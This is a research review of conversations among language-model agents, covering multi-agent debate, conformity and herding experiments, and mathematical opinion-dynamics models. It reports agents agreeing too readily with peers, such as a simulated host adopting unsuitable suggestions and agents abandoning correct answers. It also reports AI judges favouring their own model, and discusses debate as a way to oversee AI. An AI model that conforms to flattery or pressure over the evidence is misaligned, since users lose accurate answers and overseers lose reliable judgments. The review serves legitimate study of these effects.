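# Conversations among language-model agents: how they converge, persuade and herd, and what simulated discussions can tell people

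## What a conversation among agents consists of and what it is used for

A language-model agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with its own instructions and its own record of a conversation. Agents converse when a program passes each one's messages to the others and prompts them to respond. Since 2023 researchers and companies have used such conversations to solve problems, to observe how models influence one another, and to imitate discussions among people. The agents often end up agreeing, and much of the research examines how far that agreement can be trusted.

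In an early example from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo answered a multiple-choice problem about a cube. Each face carries a positive whole number, each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corners add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the faces. The first agent chose 18, the second 1001 and the third 31. The program then showed each agent the other two solutions and asked for an updated answer, and all three chose 31. This is correct because the corner total equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Each sum is at least 2, so the three must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

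The same procedure can also lead agents to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another of Du and colleagues' problems, someone reports 48 people at a concert, a figure 20% too high. One agent solved 1.2x = 48 and got the correct answer, 40. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent wrote that its peer had misread the question but repeated the peer's calculation in the same message. By the third round, both answered 38. Both debates ended in full agreement, so a reader can't tell from the agreement alone which result to trust.

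### Origins

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, households on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours resemble them, and separate districts form even though every household would accept a mixed one. The modeller writes the rule and can trace the outcome back to it. Game developers scripted their characters in a similar way, but as Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Agents*, nobody can write by hand every interaction that an open world allows.

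Park and colleagues replaced the script with a language model. Their simulated town, Smallville, had 25 agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo. They gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, twelve other agents heard about it, and five came.

Within weeks, two papers applied conversation to problem-solving. Du and colleagues drew on *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's book about the mind as a collection of simpler agents. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Liang and colleagues addressed a problem they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer tends to stand by it when reflecting alone, even if the answer is wrong. They added a second agent instructed to disagree with the first.

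### The parts of a protocol

Anyone who sets up such a conversation must first choose which models take part. Du and colleagues mostly used copies of one model (self-play), but they also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard (mixed-play). Copies of a model give different answers because it picks its words partly at random, but they share any errors from its training. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compares three kinds of committee built from current models: copies of a single model, three different models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and a mixture of GPT-5.6 Terra and two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

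An agent may also receive a persona, a description of a person or role to speak as. Du and colleagues tried the roles of professor, doctor and mathematician. In Smallville, each persona is a paragraph long. One describes John Lin, who runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program stores each phrase of the paragraph as one of his first memories.

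Small differences in the instructions also matter. Du and colleagues compared asking agents to answer "based off the opinion of other agents" with asking them to use those opinions "as additional advice". Under the second wording, the agents kept their own solutions for longer, took more rounds to agree, and agreed on better answers.

In a short debate, an agent's memory is simply the text so far. Even that can be too much: Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates their models attended mainly to the latest messages. Smallville's agents pile up far more text than a prompt can hold, so a formula selects what each one recalls:

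score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales each term to between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms, and relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. An agent can therefore receive news without being affected by it. When Park and colleagues asked an agent called Tom about the party, he said he was unsure whether there was one, but remembered that he meant to discuss the election there.

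Who reads whom is a separate choice. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe it as a network and write the answer of agent *i* in round *t* as

y(i, t) = D( x ; the answers y(j, t−1) of all agents j that i can read )

where x is the question and D stands for one round of debate. An agent's own previous answer is among those it reads. In a full network everyone reads everyone. A sparse network drops some of the links to save computation, and in a centralized one a single agent collects the replies and writes the updated response. Location does this work in Smallville, where agents notice only what lies within a fixed visual range. Order matters too. Choi and colleagues' agents all answer at once, while Liang and colleagues' debaters speak in turn, so that the second has already read the first.

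Papers count rounds differently, so comparing their numbers of rounds takes care. Choi and colleagues count the independent first answers as round zero, so a majority vote without debate is the case of zero rounds. Du and colleagues label those same first answers "Round 1" in their illustrations.

Finally, some rule has to turn the messages into a result. Choi and colleagues take a vote over the last answers. Du and colleagues look for consensus, which their agents almost always reached. Liang and colleagues use a third agent as judge. After each round it decides whether the debaters have found the solution, and if they run out of rounds it extracts an answer from the transcript. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that a judge brings the debate to a clear end, but that any bias in the judge directly affects the result. Liang and colleagues found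 one such bias, a preference for the debater running on the same model as the judge. Smallville had no such rule, and Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents afterwards and counted how many had heard the news.

Debate as a way to supervise AI, an older and separate idea, also relies on a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents against each other in a game that only one can win. The agents state their answers and argue in short turns, and a human who could not have settled the question alone decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Agents in this game have no reason to converge, since one that switches to a new argument has lost. Irving and colleagues call this unnatural for a discussion in which both sides learn. The method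 succeeds if the judge is accurate, and the latest results depend on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Among AI judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79% (a drop that chance could explain), and most settings brought no gain comparable to the human one. Some designs now borrow from both traditions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the agents to work through their disagreement together, and non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% after an ordinary adversarial debate. "Multi-agent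 debate" usually refers to debate among peers, in which the agents revise their own answers and don't have to convince anyone outside the group.

### Three uses, and what agreement means in each

Du and colleagues wanted debate to produce better answers. Convergence is welcome here because the user needs one answer and can check the method against an answer key. Researchers dispute whether debate beats simpler methods, but they agree on what would count as success.

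Qian's purpose was to study the agents. The committees discussed 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, with no answer key, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet the agents finished on the answer option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. Agreement in a study like this doesn't count as a success or a failure, and the researcher has to specify whether it means the agreement that agents express or the agreement in their choices.

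Agreeing too easily is a defect in agents that stand in for people. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no, and in time she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues list this among the simulation's errors and suspect that it came from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Du and colleagues noticed the same agreeableness in the same family of models and offered a similar explanation. In their experiments it helped the group reach an answer, although their results with a prompt that made agents more stubborn suggest that less agreeableness would have been better.

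A simulation can also be convincing without being accurate. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers by how believable they were, and the agents' answers ranked higher than those crowdworkers had written in the agents' voices. But Smallville has no real residents to check these answers against. Simulations of real individuals can meet that test. Park and colleagues recommend using agents to try out early ideas and to test theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people, but never as a substitute for human input.

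### Convergence, conformity, persuasion, herding and polarization

Psychologists distinguished kinds of agreement long before anyone did so for machines. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat in a group of seven to nine people, who each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their judgments on those trials. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. When one other member answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and *Manufacturing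 Pessimism* argues that accounts of the experiment usually overlook how much independence it found.

Some of the subjects who yielded concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, while others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* named the two pressures informational influence, which leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence, which leads a person to conform to what others expect.

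Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction with a version of Asch's task that had 24 misleading trials. Students who faced the confederates in person made an average of 7.1 errors in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.9. When students behind partitions could also win theatre tickets if their group made few errors, they made 12.5, and about half of them mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. Students who faced the confederates but wrote down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's made only 1.7. The errors made behind partitions without the prize look informational, though not purely so, because many students had not realized that nobody could identify them.

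An experimenter can interview an agent, but the agent's explanation of its answer may not reveal what produced it, so the terms for agents rest on comparisons between conditions. *Convergence* is a rise in agreement over rounds, whatever the cause. *Conformity* means that an agent adopts a peer's answer after seeing only that answer, when it would have kept its own if merely asked again. *Persuasion* is a change that a peer's reasons produce beyond the effect of seeing the peer's answer. Testing for either requires a control in which the agent is asked to reconsider without seeing a peer, since models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice. *Herding* means that a group settles on an answer because its members follow one another and not because each has evidence for it. *Polarization* means that members move apart into opposed camps. Psychologists also use "group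 polarization" to mean that discussion pushes a whole group further in the direction it already leaned, which can happen while its members converge.

The agents in the cube debate clearly converged, but the debate does not show that they persuaded one another, because each agent received its peers' answers and reasoning in the same message. Separating the effect of the answers from that of the reasoning would take three versions of the second round: one with no peer, one with the peers' answers alone and one with their full solutions. Qian credits Hao and colleagues (2026) with a comparison of this kind. Experiments on people have had the same problem. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an early study of attitudes to divorce in which Kenneth Hardy had his confederates give reasons along with their opinions. This made the test more like a real discussion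 but mixed the influence of the reasons with that of the opinions.

Conformity is sometimes reasonable, because a peer's answer is evidence if the peer is often right and reached it independently. Asch held that a consensus is productive only if each member contributes independently. Suppose that three agents answer a yes-or-no question and that each is right 70% of the time. If they answer independently and all agree, they are right with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them repeat the first, their unanimous answer is still right only 70% of the time. When the agents are copies of a single model, the accuracy of a unanimous answer can fall anywhere between these two figures even before they exchange any messages, depending on how many of their errors they share.

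## Mathematical models of how agents revise their answers

Some researchers study how agreement arises by representing each agent as a few numbers and a rule for changing them. They work out what a group of such agents would do and compare the result with real debates. The models differ mainly in what an agent takes from a peer's message.

### Counting peers' answers

Choi and colleagues represent the randomness in a language model's answers by giving each agent one positive number for every possible answer. The ratio between the numbers represents which way the agent leans, and their total represents how firmly. On a question with two options, an agent with 3 for the right option and 2 for the wrong one leans the same way as an agent with 30 and 20, but it takes ten times as many answers from peers to move the second agent as far.

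The agent answers in two random steps. It first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of choosing at random several probabilities that add up to 1. The agent's numbers are the parameters of this distribution. It then picks an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the first step, its chance of giving answer k is

P(answer k) = α(k) / (α(1) + … + α(K))

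where α(k) is the agent's number for answer k and K is the number of options. The agent at (3, 2) is therefore right with probability 3/5, or 0.60.

During a round of debate, each agent reads everyone's latest answer, including its own. It adds 1 to its first number for each correct answer and 1 to its second for each wrong one. Suppose that five agents all start at (3, 2). If four answer correctly and one doesn't, every agent moves to (7, 3) and is then right with probability 0.70. If all five are wrong, every agent moves to (3, 7) and is then right with probability 0.30.

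A single debate can thus go either way, and the proof concerns the average over many debates. Each of the five agents is right with probability 0.60, so on average three of the five answers are right. The expected belief after the round is

(3 + 5 × 0.60) / (5 + 5) = 0.60

which is where it started. In general, an agent with belief p and total S who reads n answers from agents with the same belief has an expected new belief of

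(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

The same step applies from whatever belief the group has reached, so further rounds don't change the expectation either. Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is another example. It rises and falls, but on average the gambler gains nothing by playing on.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This is true of identical agents who all read each other's answers, but it may not be true of agents arranged in a chain or a ring, whose beliefs drift apart because they see different answers. For differing agents who all read each other's answers, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the group's pooled belief is a martingale, provided that each agent's numbers add up to the same total.

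A majority vote, by contrast, does improve on the individual. If five agents are each right with probability 0.60 and answer independently, the chance that at least three are right is

0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

or about 68%. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below one half. Their guarantees are loose for small groups. For five agents at 0.60, the relevant formula promises only that the vote is right at least 10% of the time, so the exact sum is more useful.

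Voting after a debate doesn't recover the lost benefit. After one round, the five agents all hold the same belief, between 0.30 and 0.80, and if most of the first answers were wrong, they all lean toward the wrong answer. A vote after the debate is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over all possible first rounds, which is slightly less often than a vote before it.

### How the counting model fares on benchmarks

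Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, choosing the likely continuation of a passage, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 76.9% for a majority vote without debate, and 73.8% for the best of nine debate variants. With Llama 3.1-8B, it was 62.0% for a single agent, 72.4% for the majority vote, and 69.9% for the best debate variant.

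For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate variant 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%, with debate ahead on four of them. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. After one round of debate, three GPT-4 agents scored within one percentage point of the vote on each of four benchmarks. These results are stronger evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it performs worse, and all come from models that are now old.

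Earlier papers had found that debate beat voting, but some of that advantage may have come from the software that extracts the agents' answers. On the school mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they extracted answers using the rules of Du and colleagues. When they told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

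They also tested the martingale directly. They ran the next round five times from the same point in a debate on formal logic, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The fit is poorer over several rounds. In fully connected groups, the Qwen agents' average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% after the first round of debate to 40.5% after the fifth. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, but five agents averaged only 54.0% after reading each other's answers once. Expected accuracy stays constant in a martingale, so this 27-point drop means something in the exchange did harm that the counting model leaves out.

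The proof depends on each peer's answer adding 1 to the count for its option, whether the peer derived the answer carefully or guessed. In the cube debate, an agent that saw 1001 broken into 7 × 11 × 13 could check the multiplication and had good reason to give that message extra weight. The expected belief in the right answer should rise if right answers tend to come with reasons that agents find more convincing, and fall if wrong answers do. Belief is therefore a martingale when reasons make no difference, and any steady drift in a real debate is a sign that the agents respond to something besides the count.

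To see how much such a drift could achieve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing their answers once they were right. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, so they also tried two substitutes. In one, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the last round's majority. In the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

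### How many votes a group is worth

The 68% for a vote of five assumes that the agents err independently, which copies of one model don't. If a model almost always gives the right answer on 60% of questions and almost always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest, five copies will agree on almost every question and their vote will still be right about 60% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is more likely. Five independent agents who are each right with probability 0.40 produce a correct majority 32% of the time.

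Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent votes. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' votes, so that r = 0 if they err independently and r = 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each vote has variance v, the average of N independent votes has variance v/N. With correlation r, the variance of the average is

v (1 + (N − 1) r) / N

A group of n independent voters would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

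n = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Five agents with r = 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent votes. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number of votes, n, can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Five agents with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.8 votes.

The formula describes how much the group's average varies, but the accuracy of a unanimous answer depends on the exact pattern of shared errors. For example, suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time. On 80% of questions they all give the same answer from a single draw, and on the other 20% they answer independently, which makes r equal to 0.8. When all five agree, they are right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for five fully independent agents who agree.

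Debate raises the correlation further because the agents react to the same set of answers. In the counting example, one round raises r from 0 to 0.05, which reduces five votes to the equivalent of 4.2 independent ones. The reduction is larger when agents follow their peers more closely.

### Averaging opinions

Older models of group opinion don't count answers. They treat an opinion as a position on a scale and assume that people move towards one another. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's model of 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average:

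x(i, t+1) = w(i, 1) x(1, t) + … + w(i, N) x(N, t)

Here x(i, t) is person *i*'s opinion at time t, and w(i, j) is the trust that *i* places in *j*. Each person's weights add up to 1. If three people start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and each trust all three equally, they all reach 0.5 in one step. With unequal trust, the group still reaches a consensus if influence can travel between any two members and at least one member gives some weight to their own opinion. The consensus is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each person's influence.

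Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back towards each person's first opinion:

x(i, t+1) = λ × (weighted average of opinions at time t) + (1 − λ) × x(i, 0)

With λ = 0.5 and equal trust, the same three people settle at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, closer together but still in disagreement. In both models, each new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so nobody in this group can ever move below 0.2 or above 0.8, the lowest and highest starting opinions.

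Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged written opinions for 80 rounds on subjects such as Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on the subject. The researchers told some agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and others to give it 60%, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, scored every message from "against" to "for", and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

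Across 110 experiments, DeGroot's model closely predicted how long disagreement took to halve. Its equation implies that disagreement shrinks by a constant factor each round, and that this factor is roughly the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of trust weights (the largest is always 1). With an eigenvalue of 0.8, disagreement should halve about every 3.1 rounds, and with 0.9, about every 6.6. The eigenvalue is high when agents mostly trust themselves or have few neighbours. Stating the weights explicitly helped the groups agree. When Yazici and colleagues removed the percentages from the instructions, the final spread of opinions doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165.

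Yazici and colleagues used DeGroot's model to predict whether a group of agents would finish for, against or neutral. It was correct 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The subject affected the outcome far more than the starting opinions did. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, whereas groups discussing veganism tended to end in favour. Yazici and colleagues suspect that biases from the language model's training are the cause.

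The two results are compatible if each round also includes a small pull towards an opinion that the model already favours. If agents moved 3% of the way towards that opinion each round, the starting average would lose more than 90% of its influence over 80 rounds. The agents would reach agreement only slightly faster. With an eigenvalue of 0.8, disagreement would halve every 2.7 rounds instead of every 3.1. The experiment doesn't measure such a pull, but the calculation shows that a bias too weak to notice in any one reply could still determine the outcome of a long conversation.

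Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, do estimate a pull of this kind. They add a hidden "anchor" b(i) to the averaging rule:

x(i, t+1) = x(i, t) + α × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) + β(i) × (b(i) − own opinion)

An agent can now move beyond the range of the starting opinions if its anchor lies outside that range. If the anchor is the agent's own first answer, the rule reduces to Friedkin and Johnsen's.

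They tested it on groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent read one neighbour's ranked diagnoses, probabilities and explanation, then revised its own over five rounds. In one run with Llama 3.1-70B, a 2024 model, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. That was above every agent's starting value, which can't happen in models where agents only average their answers. In 77% of Llama's 30 runs, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

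With a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models leave the range in about 75% of runs, but random fluctuation alone could produce that figure. Each run has three starting probabilities and 15 later ones. If all 18 were noise around a fixed value, the highest would be among the later ones 83% of the time. Only the large movements need another explanation, and they are common only with Llama.

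Pokharel and Dantu also tested whether anchors estimated from some runs could predict another run on the same disease. For Llama, the anchor model accounted for 44% of the variation in how opinions changed from round to round, compared with about 5% for the older models. For Qwen it did no better than the older models (8% against 10%), and for gpt-oss it predicted worse than assuming the average change every time. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchor from the outputs without finding it inside the network. The anchor doesn't represent knowledge of the correct diagnosis, since Llama was the least accurate of the three, with 43% of its final diagnoses correct against 57% for the others.

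Agents can also leave the range of their starting beliefs without an anchor. In Choi and colleagues' model, five agents who all start at 0.60 can move to 0.80 if their five sampled answers happen to be right, because each agent reads the answers and not the uncertain beliefs behind them. Pokharel and Dantu's agents saw probabilities, but they may still have treated a neighbour's top choice as a vote. Every agent had a neighbour, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would also have grown more confident if asked again on its own.

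### Social pressure and tipping points

Physicists have studied opinions since the 1970s with tools they first built for magnets. In the Ising model, a magnet consists of many small "spins" that each point up or down. The spins tend to line up with one another, while heat disturbs them. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in their review *Opinion dynamics* that a yes-or-no opinion can replace a spin, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A preference for one option then corresponds to an external magnetic field.

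El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, applied this idea to about 10,000 groups of agents, nearly all with 32 members. The agents in each group either chose between two answers to one of 40 competition mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with one of 20 political statements. Each agent had a persona or, for the mathematics problems, the worked solution to a different problem as its expertise. For eight rounds the agents sent each other short messages with a position and a reason. The program sorted each agent's incoming messages by whether they came from sources it "tends to agree with" or "tends to disagree with".

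The model assumes that agents prefer positions that put them under little pressure. An agent feels social pressure when it disagrees with friendly sources or agrees with unfriendly ones, and personal pressure when it departs from its own leaning. In the simplest version, the chance that agent *i* says yes in the next round is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β × (sum of J(i, j) s(j) over the neighbours) + g(i)

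Here s(j) is neighbour *j*'s current position, J(i, j) is +1 if that neighbour is friendly and −1 if unfriendly, β is the strength of social pressure, and g(i) is the agent's own leaning. In an invented example with β = 1 and g(i) = −1, the agent leans towards no. If three of its four friends say yes and one says no, the sum is 2, h is 1, and the agent says yes with probability 0.73. If all four say yes, the probability rises to 0.95.

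El and colleagues fitted the strengths to half of the questions and tested the mathematical model on the other half. Allowing friendly and unfriendly sources to have different strengths improved the predictions considerably. On their scoring scale, always predicting "no change" would earn 50%. The model scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round, and 61% to 77% when predicting the whole discussion from the opening positions. The main experiments used small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B). The mathematical model also worked for groups of 64 agents that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring 80% to 82% on the next round. It forecasts only tendencies, because repeated runs of one group with the same personas, question and network often took different courses.

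El and colleagues found that agents grew more decided as they talked, in all four models and in every setting. They asked each agent for its position five times per round and averaged the replies, which gives a number between −1 and 1. A group's conviction is the average of the squares of these numbers, so it is high in a group split between two firm camps, even though their positions cancel out, and low in a group of undecided agents. As conviction rose, most groups also moved towards consensus. The fitted strengths suggest why opposing camps rarely lasted. Agents moved strongly towards friendly sources but hardly moved away from unfriendly ones. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, they even moved slightly towards sources they had been told they tended to disagree with.

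On the mathematics problems, groups with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than groups with a right majority switched to a wrong one. El and colleagues fitted separate strengths for neighbours who were right and neighbours who were wrong. In all four language models, friendly neighbours had more influence when they were right. For GPT-4o-mini, the friendly strengths were 2.29 for right neighbours and 1.98 for wrong ones, before adding a common term for having a connection at all. The reasons in the messages may explain the difference, but the fitted strengths don't identify the cause, because the mathematical model ignores the text of the messages and the agents had to answer without working anything out.

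Political opinions drifted too, although they have no correct answer that could justify the change. El and colleagues chose six statements where agreement leans left and six where it leans right, so that a general tendency to agree would not look like a political shift. The share of groups on the right rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma, from 52% to 67% with Qwen and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama it stayed near 53%. GPT-4o-mini's groups started clearly on the left and still moved right, so testing agents one by one would not have revealed the direction of the drift. Drift can also be unrelated to content. On the mathematics problems, Llama chose one of the two answer positions 39% of the time at first and 16% by the end, although the right answer was in each position equally often.

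All these figures come from questions that El and colleagues selected because the agents' first answers varied widely. Discussion would have had little to change on questions where a model always gives the same answer. The results therefore describe what happens when agents are unsure, but don't show how often that occurs in practice.

A closely related model explains how a slight preference can become a near-unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, follows the group's average position m, which runs from −1 (everyone chooses one option) to 1 (everyone chooses the other). If the agents are identical, the average changes roughly as

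m(t+1) = tanh[ (λ z m(t) + b) / T ]

where λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of peers an agent reads, b is the agents' own bias, and T is the amount of randomness. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation, because each agent responds to the average of the group. (Researchers have used the same approximation for the naming game, in which large groups settle on a shared word.)

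The outcome depends on whether λz/T is above or below 1. Suppose b/T is 0.05, a bias that would divide independent agents about 52 to 48. If λz/T is 0.5, the group settles near m = 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. If λz/T is 2 and the group starts evenly divided, m rises over six rounds through 0.05, 0.15, 0.33, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.94, by which point 97% of the agents have chosen the favoured option. The change at 1 is abrupt in a very large group and gradual in a group of three to ten agents, though the pattern is the same. According to the equation, more randomness, fewer links between agents or weaker conformity should all make this lock-in less likely.

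Okawa tested the prediction by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discussed which shares to buy. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At low temperatures, the investing groups settled within a round or two on portfolios heavy with American shares, and the judging groups settled as quickly on a preference for answers from their own model. At higher temperatures, these biases were weaker, the portfolios had better returns and the judges were more accurate.

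A low temperature also makes a lone agent repeat its favourite option almost every time, which complicates the test. In the equation, a bias of b = 0.1 with no conformity gives m = 0.10 at T = 1 but m = 0.96 at T = 0.05. Identical agents who ignore each other could therefore still end in consensus at low temperature. The growth of the bias after the first round, which Okawa observed in the two tasks, is stronger evidence of influence.

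Mixing models also weakened the bias. Okawa put GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, on a task with no right answer, and varied how strongly the agents favoured one option. Groups of identical models reached average positions between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. The equation accounts for this narrower range. Models with different biases and degrees of conformity reach their tipping points under different conditions, so averaging their S-shaped curves produces a gentler slope than any one of them has.

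### Where the models conflict

The most basic difference between the models is how strongly a majority influences an agent. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent that reads a set of answers of which 60% are right moves its belief towards 60% and no further, so a majority's influence is proportional to its size. In Okawa's model, a group divided 60 to 40 with λz/T = 2 moves to 69 to 31 in the next round, even without any bias. Proportional influence leaves the group's average unchanged, whereas stronger influence amplifies the initial majority, whether it is right or wrong. Experiments that measure how often agents give way to majorities of different sizes can show which account fits a particular language model and task.

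Amplification alone doesn't explain why El and colleagues' groups became more accurate, because it would entrench wrong majorities as well as right ones. Their finding contradicts the martingale because they let the strength of a neighbour's influence depend on whether the neighbour is right, whereas Choi and colleagues give every answer the same weight. El and colleagues also chose problems on which the agents wavered, whereas Choi and colleagues used whole benchmarks or random samples of them, so each result may hold for the kind of question it was tested on.

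The models also differ on whether starting opinions matter. In DeGroot's model, where agents have no preference of their own, starting opinions determine the outcome completely. If agents have an anchor or a bias towards one answer, the influence of their starting opinions can fade until only that preference matters, as seems to have happened in Yazici and colleagues' discussions. In Okawa's model, the effect of starting opinions depends on the balance between conformity and bias. If conformity is strong and the bias slight, a group that starts with a clear majority against the bias can keep that majority indefinitely. Rerunning a simulated discussion with the starting majority reversed can test whether the group's conclusion reflects its members' starting views.

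Even the sign of peer influence can change between experiments. El and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini followed friendly neighbours more strongly than their other three models did. Okawa fitted the same kind of equation to the GPT-4.1 models and got negative conformity values, meaning that the models tended to move away from their peers' choices. The experiments used different model versions, but they also showed the agents different information. Okawa's agents saw a bare list of other agents' answers, while El and colleagues' agents saw reasons from sources that the prompt described as ones they usually agreed with. A fitted conformity value therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and is a poor guide to how the model will behave under another protocol.

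## Experiments on questions with a known answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether agents change their answers for the better. Even if individual agents improve, the group's final answer may stay the same.

### Changes with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, examined both points with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that usually offers ten options. They disagreed on 1,048 questions. The analysis covered 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. In each case, the agent started from its first answer and answered again in three separate runs, once with no information from the other four agents, once with their answers, and once with their answers and reasoning.

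GPT-4o changed 37.0% of its answers when it was alone, 46.9% when it saw its peers' answers, and 50.6% when it also saw their reasoning. A researcher who ran only the full debate would see about half the answers change and might attribute all of the changes to the peers. Of the changes made after agents saw their peers' answers, 55% came from agents that also changed their answers when alone.

To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues took the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers but not their reasoning. In another 487, the agent changed its answer only after reading the peers' reasoning, as one would expect from persuasion.

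These figures cover only contested questions, and chance affects them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, even with the sampling temperature at zero. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary call might have changed it in another, so some of the 960 would probably have changed without any peers. The wording of the control prompt also affects how often answers change. On the same questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

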